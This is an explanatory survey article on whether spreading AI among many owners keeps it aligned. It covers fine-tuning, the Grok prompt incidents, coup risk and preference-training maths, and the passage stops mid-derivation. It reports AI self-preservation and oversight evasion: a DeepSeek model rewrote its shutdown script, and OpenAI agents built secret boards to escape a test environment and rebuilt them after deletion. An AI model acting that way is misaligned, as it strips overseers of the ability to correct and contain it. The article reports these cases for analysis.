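# Decentralised AI deployment: does spreading AI among many independent owners keep it aligned with its users?

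## What decentralised deployment is, and whom an AI can be aligned with

In decentralised deployment of artificial intelligence (AI), many independent owners each control their own copy of an AI model, the values it acts on and what it is used for. Under the more familiar centralised arrangement, a company trains a model, keeps it on its own servers and sets the rules for everyone who uses it. People disagree about how decentralisation affects alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what some person or group intends or values. Several developers, including Thinking Machines and Meta, argue that AI will stay closer to what people want if many people own and direct it. Critics reply that owners can damage a model's safeguards without noticing, or remove them on purpose. Judging between these views requires some understanding of how a model comes to behave as it does and who can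 change that behaviour.

### How a model gets its behaviour

A language model is essentially a very large collection of learned numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn input text into output text. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and change it. The organisation that first trains a model is its developer. The developer starts with random weights and adjusts them over an enormous body of text so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). The adjustments aim to reduce the sum of −log p over the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which can continue a recipe, a legal brief or a string of abuse about equally well. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since lists of questions are also common in its training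 text.

Assistant training comes next. The developer first trains the model on example conversations. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer scores the attempts and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This stage can be large. The Chinese company Moonshot AI, announcing Kimi K3.1 Pro on its Kimi website, describes the model as its earlier Kimi K3 with substantially more of this later training, spread over hundreds of kinds of task.

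Safety training is the part of the developer's training meant to make a model refuse dangerous requests, behave honestly and stay within limits. It mostly uses the same methods as the rest of assistant training, with different examples and scores. Its effects are not stored in a separate part of the model file, so later training for an unrelated purpose can disrupt them.

Whoever runs the finished model can still alter its behaviour in several ways. A system prompt is a block of instructions that the operator of a service places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. With stored memory, software saves notes from earlier conversations (such as "vegetarian, dislikes long answers") and inserts them into later ones. Neither changes the model's weights, and deleting the text undoes its effect. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. It changes the weights,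 so its effects carry over into conversations where no instruction mentions them.

Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a great deal of memory, but low-rank fine-tuning needs much less. A model's weights are stored in matrices. One such matrix, W, might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. The owner freezes W, trains two thin matrices, B with 4,096 rows and 8 columns and A with 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and then runs the model with W + BA in place of W. Together B and A hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 per cent of what W holds, but training them can still change the model's behaviour a lot. The method is called low-rank because the product BA, though as large as W, has a rank of at most 8. An owner can fine-tune a small model this way on one graphics card and store the trained matrices in a small file.

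### Four degrees of distribution

People use the phrase "distributed AI" for arrangements that have little in common. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness*, object to sorting AI into "open" and "closed", because an AI system is a stack of components (such as computing hardware, data, weights, system prompts and operational control) and different parties control different components. To work out whose values an AI acts on, it helps to distinguish four arrangements. In the table, the "owner" is the person or organisation that controls a copy of a model and decides how to train it further and run it. The "user" is the person who works with the AI, and is often not the owner.

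| Who decides on | Hosted access | Hosted customisation | Downloaded weights | Own training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Company | Customer | Owner | Owner |
| Fine-tuning | Company | Customer, on the company's terms | Owner | Owner |
| Filters and logs around the model | Company | Company | Owner | Owner |
| Withdrawing or replacing the model | Company | Company | Owner | Owner |
| Original training data and safety training | Company | Company | Developer | Owner |

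Meta's plan for personal agents is a case of hosted access. (An agent is an AI that carries out tasks over many steps on someone's behalf.) Axios' *Zuckerberg* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wants everyone to have free or affordable access to such tools, with an auction to share out computing power among paying users and a private mode in which even Meta could not see a person's information. Zuckerberg regards control by a single entity as AI's biggest risk. Yet these agents would run on weights that Meta chooses and can replace, while users would decide what to ask their agents and perhaps what the agents remember. Even if a billion people had such agents, ownership would still be concentrated. The private mode would restrict who can read a conversation without changing who sets the agent's values.

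Hosted customisation gives the customer much more control. Thinking Machines, an American developer, runs a platform called Tinker on which customers fine-tune models. Its *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced a new model that was offered first through Tinker, with closed weights. The company planned to publish the weights a week later, once outside testers had finished their safety checks. In the meantime, customers could shape much of the model's manner and priorities by choosing the training examples, but the company kept the weights and could end the service.

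A developer loses that power with an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights and the developer cannot recall them. In early November, Moonshot put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The owner of a copy can rewrite the prompt, fine-tune the model and keep running it whatever Moonshot later decides.

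The owner also loses any protection the developer built around the model rather than into it. The evaluator Concordia AI found that a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of tests without the provider's guardrails, against 12 per cent with filters active, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). This is one evaluation of one model, but it shows why approving a hosted service need not settle whether the weights are fit to publish. About a week later, DeepSeek adopted a policy requiring separate approvals for its hosted services and its downloadable weights.

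An owner who trains their own model controls every row of the table. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) gives the example of a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code. Few can afford this, and those who can may still depend partly on other models. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* noted that Thinking Machines trained its first model, Inkling, from scratch, but in the final phase used data generated by other open models, including an earlier Kimi model.

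Strictly speaking, decentralised deployment begins with downloaded weights, and hosted customisation is only partly decentralised. Two facts complicate the picture of many independent owners. First, Moonshot puts Kimi K3.1 Pro in the class of three trillion weights, which would fill about 1.5 terabytes of memory at half a byte each, so most people who want their own copy will have to rent machines from someone else. Second, most downloads are of far smaller models. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese report on Hugging Face's summer 2026 survey, says that models with under one billion weights account for 83 per cent of all downloads to date and those with over 100 billion for 1 per cent, counting only models of known size.

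The other is common descent, because independent owners very often use models derived from the same original. According to the same survey, 1.5 per cent of the model collections on Hugging Face account for 99.2 per cent of downloads. By December developers had built more than 170,000 models on Qwen, the family released by the Chinese company Alibaba, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). Owners also cannot readily check what went into the original model. Of sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla examined, none came with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

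### Aligned with whom?

Suppose an appliance shop downloads a model, fine-tunes it on transcripts of its best salespeople and installs it on its website as a sales assistant. A customer writes that their six-year-old washing machine has stopped draining and asks which new one to buy. The filter may well be clogged, in which case ten minutes of cleaning would fix the machine for free.

An assistant aligned with the user, meaning with the customer's own goals and interests, would mention the filter first. If the shop cares mainly about this month's takings, an assistant aligned with the owner would recommend a 700-euro machine and an extended warranty. The developer, fearing accidents and blame, may have used safety training to steer the model away from repair advice on electrical appliances. The assistant would then tell the customer to call a technician, so the customer would pay for the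 visit and the shop would lose a sale. Society also has an interest in truthful selling and in fewer repairable machines being scrapped.

So far society and the customer are on the same side. That changes if the customer next asks for help in writing a false claim that the machine arrived broken, in order to get a refund. Here alignment to the user would mean assisting in a small fraud, at the expense of the shop and eventually of its other customers. To call an AI "aligned" without naming the party is therefore to leave out most of the information. (The customer's goals and interests can also come apart, since this customer did, after all, ask for a new machine.)

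The shop in this story is an example of decentralised deployment, since it is independent, holds its own copy of the AI and has chosen the AI's values. The customer has gained nothing from that. Control over the weights lets the owner align the AI with the owner's ends, which helps the user only if the user is the owner, or if something else, such as a nearby competitor or a consumer-protection law, gives the owner reason to care about the user. Centralisation doesn't guarantee the customer anything better. A large company hosting the same assistant might forbid shops to deceive their customers, but it might equally take a commission on the warranties. Still, a case for decentralised deployment as a protection for users has to show why an AI aligned with its owner would also be aligned with its users, and it is not obvious that this can always be shown.

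The same shop shows the difference between misuse and misalignment. Misuse is harm that an AI does because its owner or user wants it done. If the shop instructs the assistant to tell customers that old machines are beyond repair, and the assistant complies, it is well aligned with its owner and the fault is the shop's. Suppose instead that the shop wanted only a friendly manner, but the assistant also learned from the transcripts to invent defects. Nobody intended that, so the assistant is misaligned with its owner as well as with the customer. The customer may read the same false sentence in both cases, but the remedies differ. The threat of a fine may deter a dishonest shop, whereas an honest one needs better training examples and a test that would have caught the habit.

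Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* draws a similar distinction at a larger scale, between human misuse, such as terrorism, and loss of control, meaning an AI that turns against people. It treats open weights as impossible to secure permanently against either, because anyone can download a model and retrain it. It also calls open weights the only way an AI can truly be the user's property. Both claims follow from users having their own copy of the weights.

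### How things stand in late 2026

Owners can now choose from several strong open-weight models. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads on most general comparisons. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December, and other contenders include GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, Mistral Large 4 and Inkling 2 Small. Chinese models overtook American ones in adoption in the summer of 2025 and then widened their lead, according to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026).

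The gap between open-weight models and the best closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, is usually measured in time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open-weight model's score on a common index and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they had not released, which would make the true gap longer. Using a different index, the research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, which is about the difference in ability between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

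Averages like these hide large differences between tasks. In the comparison that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 per cent on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, ahead of the 75.2 per cent scored by Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest closed model in the table. On Amazon's internal test of very long tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 72.6 per cent and the best open-weight model, Ergo, scored 20.5. The gap in computer attack and defence lies between these two. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the group's findings, puts that lag at six to seven months as of October. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August that the UK's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months.

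The Astral Codex Ten essay estimates the lag at about six months, and infers that if closed models were aligned and open ones dangerous, the closed ones would provide that much time to warn people and prepare. The lag is half as long by Raschka's figure for Kimi, but six months is still roughly right for hacking, where the essay expects trouble first.

The political argument peaked on 24 July 2026 with an open letter on Microsoft's website, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, among them Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia, IBM, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. The signatories urge American policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. They argue that open weights lower costs, strengthen competition and let outsiders find and repair flaws, and that reliance on a few closed models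 creates single points of failure. They concede that developers cannot control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". Many of them sell chips, hosting or software to people who run such models, which helps to explain why so many signed but does not make them wrong. The control they have in mind is largely that of organisations, like the shop in the example above, over their data, costs and choice of supplier.

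Anthropic did not sign the letter, but it made what Astral Codex Ten calls an ambiguous statement of support for open-weight models without dangerous capabilities. Thinking Machines, which had published the weights of Inkling nine days before the letter appeared, is not on the list of signatories either.

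## The argument that many owners keep AI aligned

The companies behind the July letter defended open weights mainly for reasons of cost, competition and control over their own data. Four other statements from the same summer go further and argue that spreading AI among many owners is itself a source of safety.

The phrase "decentralized alignment" comes from Thinking Machines' July 2026 manifesto, *The Future Worth Building Is Human*. The company wants people to own AIs and train them on their own knowledge and values, and it sees alignment as a property of a whole population of differing AIs. Mark Zuckerberg's essay for Meta, *The Future is for Everyone* (10 August), is about superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. It defines alignment as "helping each person achieve their goals, not ours", within legal and safety limits. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI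 safety but was speaking only for himself, argues in *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory) that no party should have a monopoly on intelligence, including a government, a careful laboratory or the AI itself. In *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam prefers a "Plural" world of many competing AIs to a "Singleton" world in which one supposedly perfect AI keeps everyone safe.

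The idea is older than today's models. In June 2015 Sam Altman, who was planning the laboratory that became OpenAI, told Elon Musk that the laboratory should build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment". He called this the distributed version of the future "that seems the safest", in an email reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. The Decoder records that Musk replied "Agree on all". That December OpenAI announced that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) and Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, both reproduced that wording at the time. The version now on the company's website (OpenAI, 2015) has "as possible" without "safely". The original wording made safety a limit on distribution,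 whereas Altman's email had presented distribution as the way to make the future safe.

### The premises

None of the four statements of 2026 sets the argument out step by step, but its parts fit together like this:

1. People's values differ, and no single AI can fit all of them at once. Zuckerberg and Thinking Machines hold this.
2. Much of the knowledge needed to decide what an AI should do is local and unspoken, so nobody can collect it in one place. This is Thinking Machines' premise.
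3. Whoever sets the values of everyone's AI holds a power that others can capture and that the holder can abuse. All four hold some version of this.
4. Owners can put their own values into a model, and to do it properly they must train the weights. Thinking Machines holds both halves. Zuckerberg assumes that agents can take on a person's values, without asking that the person hold the weights.
5. Many AIs with different owners and values will check one another. Zuckerberg and Naam rely on this, and Thinking Machines expects such AIs to disagree, compete and learn from each other.

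Conclusion: AI will stay closer to what people want if many owners hold and shape it than if a few companies decide its values.

Only Thinking Machines' argument relies on everything in the list. Barak's argument is almost entirely political. It rests on the danger of concentrated power and invokes the checks and balances of the American constitution. Barak also thinks developers can and should train guardrails into their models, and denies only that a model's good character could replace democratic decision-making.

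### Values that nobody can average

Zuckerberg writes in the Meta essay that "humanity is not a monoculture" and that there is no technical way to satisfy opposing interests all at once. Two weeks earlier, according to *Mark Zuckerberg Is 'Skeptical' of Silicon Valley Approach to AI* (Knapp, 2026), he had called a single superintelligence aligned with everyone "literally impossible". The essay gives the small example of an unnamed leading model that refused to help draft a letter to prospective parents at a school on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical, a view many parents and teachers do not share.

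The argument is right that separate AIs can satisfy people who disagree better than one shared AI can, as a toy calculation shows. Let an AI's conduct on some disputed matter be a setting x between 0 and 10, let person i want the setting v_i, and let that person's dissatisfaction be (x − v_i)². The single setting that minimises average dissatisfaction is the average of all the v_i, and the average dissatisfaction that remains equals their variance. If half the people want 0 and half want 10, the best common setting is 5, which leaves everyone with a dissatisfaction of 25. If each person instead has an AI set to what they want, everyone's dissatisfaction is zero.

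It drops to zero only because the calculation assumes that each person cares only about their own AI. A landlord's AI that screens applicants matters to the applicants too, and giving each side its own AI doesn't resolve a conflict between their interests. The calculation is also an argument against uniform values more than against central hosting, since a company could run one model and let each customer choose a setting. And an owner is often a group. A hospital's 5,000 staff have different values, and whoever controls the hospital's model must pick one x for all of them. Decentralisation makes the groups smaller, which generally reduces the variance within each, but the problem remains unless every person is an owner.

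### Hayek's argument about knowledge

Thinking Machines takes its second premise from the economist Friedrich Hayek. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek argued that central planning fails, however clever the planners are, because the facts they need are scattered among millions of people and change daily. Prices solve this problem without anyone having to gather the facts. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less of it without having to know why. The company also takes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi the point that much knowledge is tacit. A chef adjusting a recipe or a shopkeeper rearranging a display could not write down everything that guides the decision.

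The manifesto makes exceptions for chess and mathematics, where AI can advance quickly without people because the goal is fixed and easy to state and no relevant knowledge is hidden. The company argues that most work is different, so AI must itself be dispersed to use dispersed knowledge. It cites Toyota, which in 2014 brought expert craftsmen back onto its automated production line so the firm would keep learning how to teach its machines.

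This is a good argument for letting the people who do the work adapt the AI they use, but it has a gap as an argument about alignment. The manifesto uses Hayek's point that knowledge is dispersed but leaves out his point that prices lead people to respond to needs they would otherwise ignore. When the price of tin rises, a manufacturer uses less of it, which leaves more for strangers who need it. An AI trained on a shopkeeper's goals receives no comparable signal about the customers it misleads, unless a law, a lawsuit or a competitor supplies one. Economists have long recognised the same weakness in markets, where a factory doesn't pay for the smoke it sends over the town.

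The manifesto also needs a separate argument for extending its claim from knowledge to values. It asserts that values, "just like human knowledge", are held by individuals and are hard to consolidate. That is plausible, but a shopkeeper who knows best how to arrange the shelves does not have similar authority over what the shop owes its customers.

### What happened to Grok

Grok, the chatbot that Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, is a well-documented example of the danger of a single source of values. A few sentences in its system prompt were enough to cause its best-known failures, without any retraining.

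In February 2025, users who asked Grok to show its reasoning about who spread the most misinformation found an instruction to ignore sources that named Musk or Donald Trump. An xAI engineer blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and said that Musk was not involved (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). xAI withdrew the instruction. The company later admitted that someone had changed Grok's prompt at about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May to make it give a particular answer on a political topic (Gizmodo, *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*). After the change, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball, animals or taxes. xAI also admitted that the person had bypassed its review of prompt changes (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide'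 Glitches*).

In July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI called this an accident. An update late on 7 July restored outdated instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI removed parts of the instructions to find which ones had caused the behaviour, and Willison (2025) quotes the lines it identified. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", and others told it to match the tone of a post and keep the reply engaging. Together they led Grok to prioritise fitting in with a thread, even a hateful one, over its other values. Czopek also points to a prompt that xAI had published over the preceding holiday weekend, which encouraged politically incorrect claims.

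Other changes followed the owner's wishes. When Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and Grok's answer changed to low fertility rates (WUSF, 2025). To measure the overall drift, the New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions from a University of Chicago research centre under xAI's successive system prompts (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*). By 11 July more than half the answers had moved to the right, mostly those on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly those on social issues such as abortion, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). So the owner could shift the model's politics, though not very precisely. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot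 turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) reported that Grok 4, released that week, often looked up Musk's positions before answering.

Over six months, then, an owner, an employee, an unidentified insider and a piece of outdated code each changed one service's values. This strongly supports the premise about capture, but it is weaker support for having many owners. Anyone who runs their own copy of a model can make the same mistake in its prompt, probably with fewer people watching. People noticed Grok's faults quickly because many of them saw its posts, and xAI could then fix every conversation at once. An appliance shop's assistant might go wrong for months before anyone complained, although only the shop's customers would suffer. Users who disliked Grok could also switch to a rival chatbot, and a handful of competing companies is enough to provide that much protection, even if users don't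 own the weights.

### AI and the seizure of power

A biased chatbot is a mild example of what worries advocates of decentralisation. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could take over a state using AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects, and that established democracies are also at risk.

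*AI-enabled coups*, a report published by the research group Forethought, starts from the fact that even dictators need other people today. Soldiers have to fight and civil servants have to administer, and either may refuse. AI could remove that check. The report names three risk factors: AI workforces could be loyal only to an institution's leader, AIs could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people could have sole access to the capabilities that a coup requires.

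This analysis concerns systems that mostly do not exist yet, so it can't show how probable such a coup is. It does support the premise about capture by describing how capture could happen, through a mechanism more serious than bad prompts. Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to set and enforce rules against misuse, audit models for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with multiple stakeholders. They also want governments to oversee those projects more closely and to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Only some of these measures decentralise AI, and none requires letting anyone download the weights. Auditing and oversight are easier when there are few projects to inspect.

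### Owners' values and mutual checks

The positive half of the argument has to show that many owners would do better. Thinking Machines says that an owner's values must be trained into the weights, because a prompt changes only a model's surface behaviour and not its deeper habits. Grok's history suggests that a prompt can have fairly deep effects, but it also gives some support to the company's second reason, which is that a model that readily adopts whatever values are in its prompt will also adopt an attacker's. A hosted model that serves everyone must therefore either resist such changes, which makes it a poor fit for most users, or accept them, which makes it easy to subvert. An owner who trains the weights could in principle have a model that holds firmly to the owner's own values. In its manifesto, the company acknowledges that the power to shape a model can also be used for harm,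 and promises research on making models safer "without taking away ownership".

Zuckerberg offers two thought experiments to support the idea of mutual checking. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. Similarly, if only one person had superhuman hacking skill, they could break into almost anything, but if everyone had it, people would use it to find and fix weak points first.

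The courtroom is a favourable example because equal lawyers improve a contest that already has a judge, rules of evidence and an opposing party. In computer security, nobody makes the two sides take turns, and the outcome depends on whether defenders can repair systems faster than attackers find holes. Zuckerberg seems to accept this, because he also writes in the Meta essay that defenders must always have more power and resources than bad actors, and in some cases more advanced models. That policy is sensible, but it requires some capabilities to stay unequal and somebody to decide who counts as a defender.

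The essay also describes how the balance could fail. An AI that improves itself might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt of power. It could then outweigh everyone else combined while running on just under one per cent of the world's computing capacity. Zuckerberg answers that several laboratories might reach this point at about the same time, and that companies such as Meta should build enough capacity to keep up while reserving most of it for people's own goals. In that scenario, a few very large companies would keep a runaway AI in check, and the billions of personal agents would contribute little.

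### Control and distribution

The journalist Casey Newton, in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, objects that Zuckerberg treats safety as a question of who has power over AI, when the first question is whether anyone can control it. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, writes that in the preceding weeks models from Anthropic and OpenAI had hacked people and organisations during routine security tests. OpenAI's agents had also set up secret message boards to coordinate their escape from a test environment, and rebuilt the boards after the company deleted them. Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the essay appeared days after a Meta model hacked another company.

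If a developer cannot restrain its AI, giving the AI to more people does not make it restrainable. AIs might still restrain one another, but the case for many owners then depends far more on their doing so. These incidents also weaken Naam's point that the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments, while the fear of concentrated power rests on more than a century of history. They are real events, though they fall far short of a runaway AI.

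Newton adds that Zuckerberg never explains what to do about harm that cannot be corrected afterwards, such as an engineered pandemic. Zuckerberg's essay recommends controls on physical materials and faster development of cures to deal with biological weapons. It also says that strategy should change if harmful examples emerge, but that works only if the first example is survivable.

A little arithmetic shows why the kind of harm matters so much. Suppose that any owner has a one per cent chance, on a given day, of running an AI with a dangerous fault. If a single owner serves everybody, there is a one per cent chance that everybody's AI is faulty. With 1,000 independent owners of equal size, about ten run faulty AIs on a typical day, and the chance that all of them do is practically nil. But the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^1000, or about 99.996 per cent. The expected share of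 faulty AIs is the same in both cases. For slanted political answers, ten small faults are much better than one universal fault. For a pandemic, one may be enough. (The sum flatters decentralisation by treating the owners as independent, when most of their models descend from the same few originals. It may flatter centralisation less obviously, if a large company with a great deal at stake errs as often as anyone else.)

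### Access without power

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued for widely distributed AI for decades, replied to Zuckerberg on the day the essay came out. He shares the goal but, as Shimabukuro reports the reply, objects that a balance of power among the users of a system is different from a balance of power over the system. If every personal agent runs on Meta's machines under Meta's licences, Meta is handing out access and keeping the power: "This is home ownership in a company town." Goertzel also notes exceptions to "everyone", including export controls and privileged access for American defence and intelligence agencies, and complains that the essay contains almost nothing on how anyone would build a superintelligence's values.

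Meta released the weights of one model, Muse Glimmer, along with the essay, and promised to open a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2. It also said that its independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases, Axios reported. The open weights are a real but partial answer. The board is a check inside the company and gives users no more control. Users also need machines to run the open models, and Meta is one of five companies that own two-thirds of the world's computing capacity, according to *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026).

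Mike Masnick, another long-standing supporter of decentralisation, agrees with nearly everything Zuckerberg says about open models but doesn't trust any of it coming from Meta. Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026) describes how Facebook drew people from an open web into a closed service and sued a company that tried to build on top of it. Masnick suspects that Zuckerberg became concerned about concentration at about the time Meta fell behind in AI. Thinking Machines also has an interest, since it sells tools for customising models. Such motives are a reason to examine the companies' terms closely, but Goertzel's objection is to the argument itself. He shows that Zuckerberg's premises, if true, support a more radical arrangement than the one Meta is mainly building.

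### From one ruler to many owners

Much of the argument's force comes from how bad the alternative is. Barak opposes an AI "benevolent dictator" and recalls that Soviet spies in the McCarthy era and terrorists in the years before Edward Snowden's disclosures were real threats, but were used to justify losses of liberty that Americans later regretted. Naam puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks AI is too powerful for a plural world, and concedes that such a world would bring accidents and malicious use. Even if all of this is right, it doesn't show that having many owners is safe. The alternatives to a dictator include a dozen competing laboratories under strict public oversight and a few shared systems run by several parties, as well as model weights on every computer.

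Naam's historical argument has a similar limit. The printing press, the internet and mobile phones improved life on the whole despite the harm they brought, but other technologies have a worse record when widely held. Rod Deyo, a reader, asked in a comment below the essay how Naam would like a world with a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The dispute is about which of these technologies AI resembles, and placing the burden of proof on one side does not settle it.

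The argument also gives no reason to think that AI aligned with its owner will serve anyone else, such as the appliance shop's customers. Some owners will want to cheat or hurt people, which Zuckerberg ignores, according to 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence*. Others will mean well but neglect people who aren't present. Trajano, writing from Singapore in *No, Mark Zuckerberg, the future is not yet for everyone*, says it remains an open question whether universal access would improve society, and that much depends on infrastructure, skills and institutions.

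Evidence can settle a good part of this dispute. People's values clearly conflict, so no single way of behaving can satisfy all of them, but the other premises are empirical. Researchers can measure how much local knowledge a centrally run AI picks up from its users, and they can study how often those in charge have abused their position, with Grok as a recent example. They can also test whether AIs with different owners check one another or fail together, and whether owners can put their own values into a model. If a shop that trains a model to sound friendly also weakens its refusals, more owners will mean more damaged models, even if the case against a single ruler is good.

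## How an owner puts values into a model

An owner can give an AI particular values in four main ways: writing instructions into the prompt, letting the software build up notes about the user, training the model on examples of good behaviour, or training it on choices between better and worse replies. Suppose the appliance shop's new, honest owner wants the assistant to suggest a cheap repair before a new machine.

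### Prompts, memories and examples

The quickest method is to add a line to the system prompt, such as "If a repair would probably cost under 100 euros, mention it first." The owner can write or remove it in a minute, but the results vary a good deal with phrasing. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) tried three wordings of the same request on a small Llama model with the same 50 questions, and the measured shift towards the requested values ranged from 12.6 to 29.2 per cent.

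Stored memory can add details about each customer, such as that they live in a fourth-floor flat without a lift. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such methods can be no better than their retrieval step, since a note the software fails to find has no effect. Memory also tends to hold facts about people more than their priorities, which are harder to put in a note.

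For supervised fine-tuning, the proprietor collects perhaps 500 customer questions, writes the reply a good salesperson would give to each, and trains the model on the pairs. The objective is the same as in the original training, so each step makes the proprietor's replies a little more probable. If this works, the model will also suggest repairs for machines that none of the examples mentioned. But the proprietor does not control what else it learns. If all 500 replies are brief and confident, the model's replies will probably become so too, even about machines its training data barely covered.

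### Training on preferences

It is often easier to recognise a good reply than to write one. In preference training, the model writes two replies to the same question and a person picks the better. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that each reply y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), a number for how good the person finds it, and that

P(person prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t).

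Equal rewards give a 50 per cent chance, and a gap of 2 gives about 88 per cent. The trainer fits r to the recorded choices and then adjusts the model π to maximise

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The first term is the average reward of the model's replies. The second is a penalty for drifting from the starting model π₀. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the new model's replies, and β sets the size of the penalty per unit of drift. The penalty is needed because r is only a fitted estimate, and maximising it without limit would produce strange replies that score well but that nobody likes.

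The best possible model under this objective gives each reply a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). If two replies start out equally likely and one has a reward 2 points higher, the higher-reward reply becomes 7.4 times as likely as the other when β = 1, but only 1.6 times as likely when β = 4. A larger β therefore gives the owner's preferences less weight relative to the behaviour the developer trained in. The penalty applies to any departure from π₀, so it protects the developer's safety training only incidentally.

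*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) notes that direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this relation between reward and best model to avoid fitting a separate reward at all. For each pair in which the person preferred y₁, DPO reduces

−log σ(β log[π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)] − β log[π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x)]),

which raises the probability of the preferred reply, relative to where it started, against that of the rejected one. An owner can therefore do preference training with nothing more than a list of pairs and a copy of the weights.

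### One reward for everybody, or one each

The objective above has a single reward r, so when many people supply the choices, r has to fit all of their choices together. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who likes formal replies and another who likes casual ones. The shared reward comes out about equal for both styles and satisfies neither user.

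With three users, the result can be worse than indifference. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each ask whether to take a better-paid job 500 kilometres away, and the model can give four replies. The invented numbers show how much each person would like each reply.

| Reply | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take it, for your career | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Stay near your parents | 2 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
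| Go only if your savings cover the move | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| A list of pros and cons | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The list has the highest average and is nobody's favourite. If all four replies start out equally likely and β = 1, a model trained on the average gives the list 48 per cent of the time and each of the other replies about 17 per cent. Ana's average score is then 4.5. Lowering β, so that training pushes harder, only makes the model hand out the list more often, and no one's score can rise above 5. (Real training sees choices instead of scores, but these point the same way. Two of the three users prefer the list to any given alternative, so it wins about 65 per cent of the pooled comparisons.)

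The remedy is to give each user u a separate reward and, in effect, a separate model:

J_u(π_u) = E[r_u(x, y)] − β · KL(π_u ‖ π₀).

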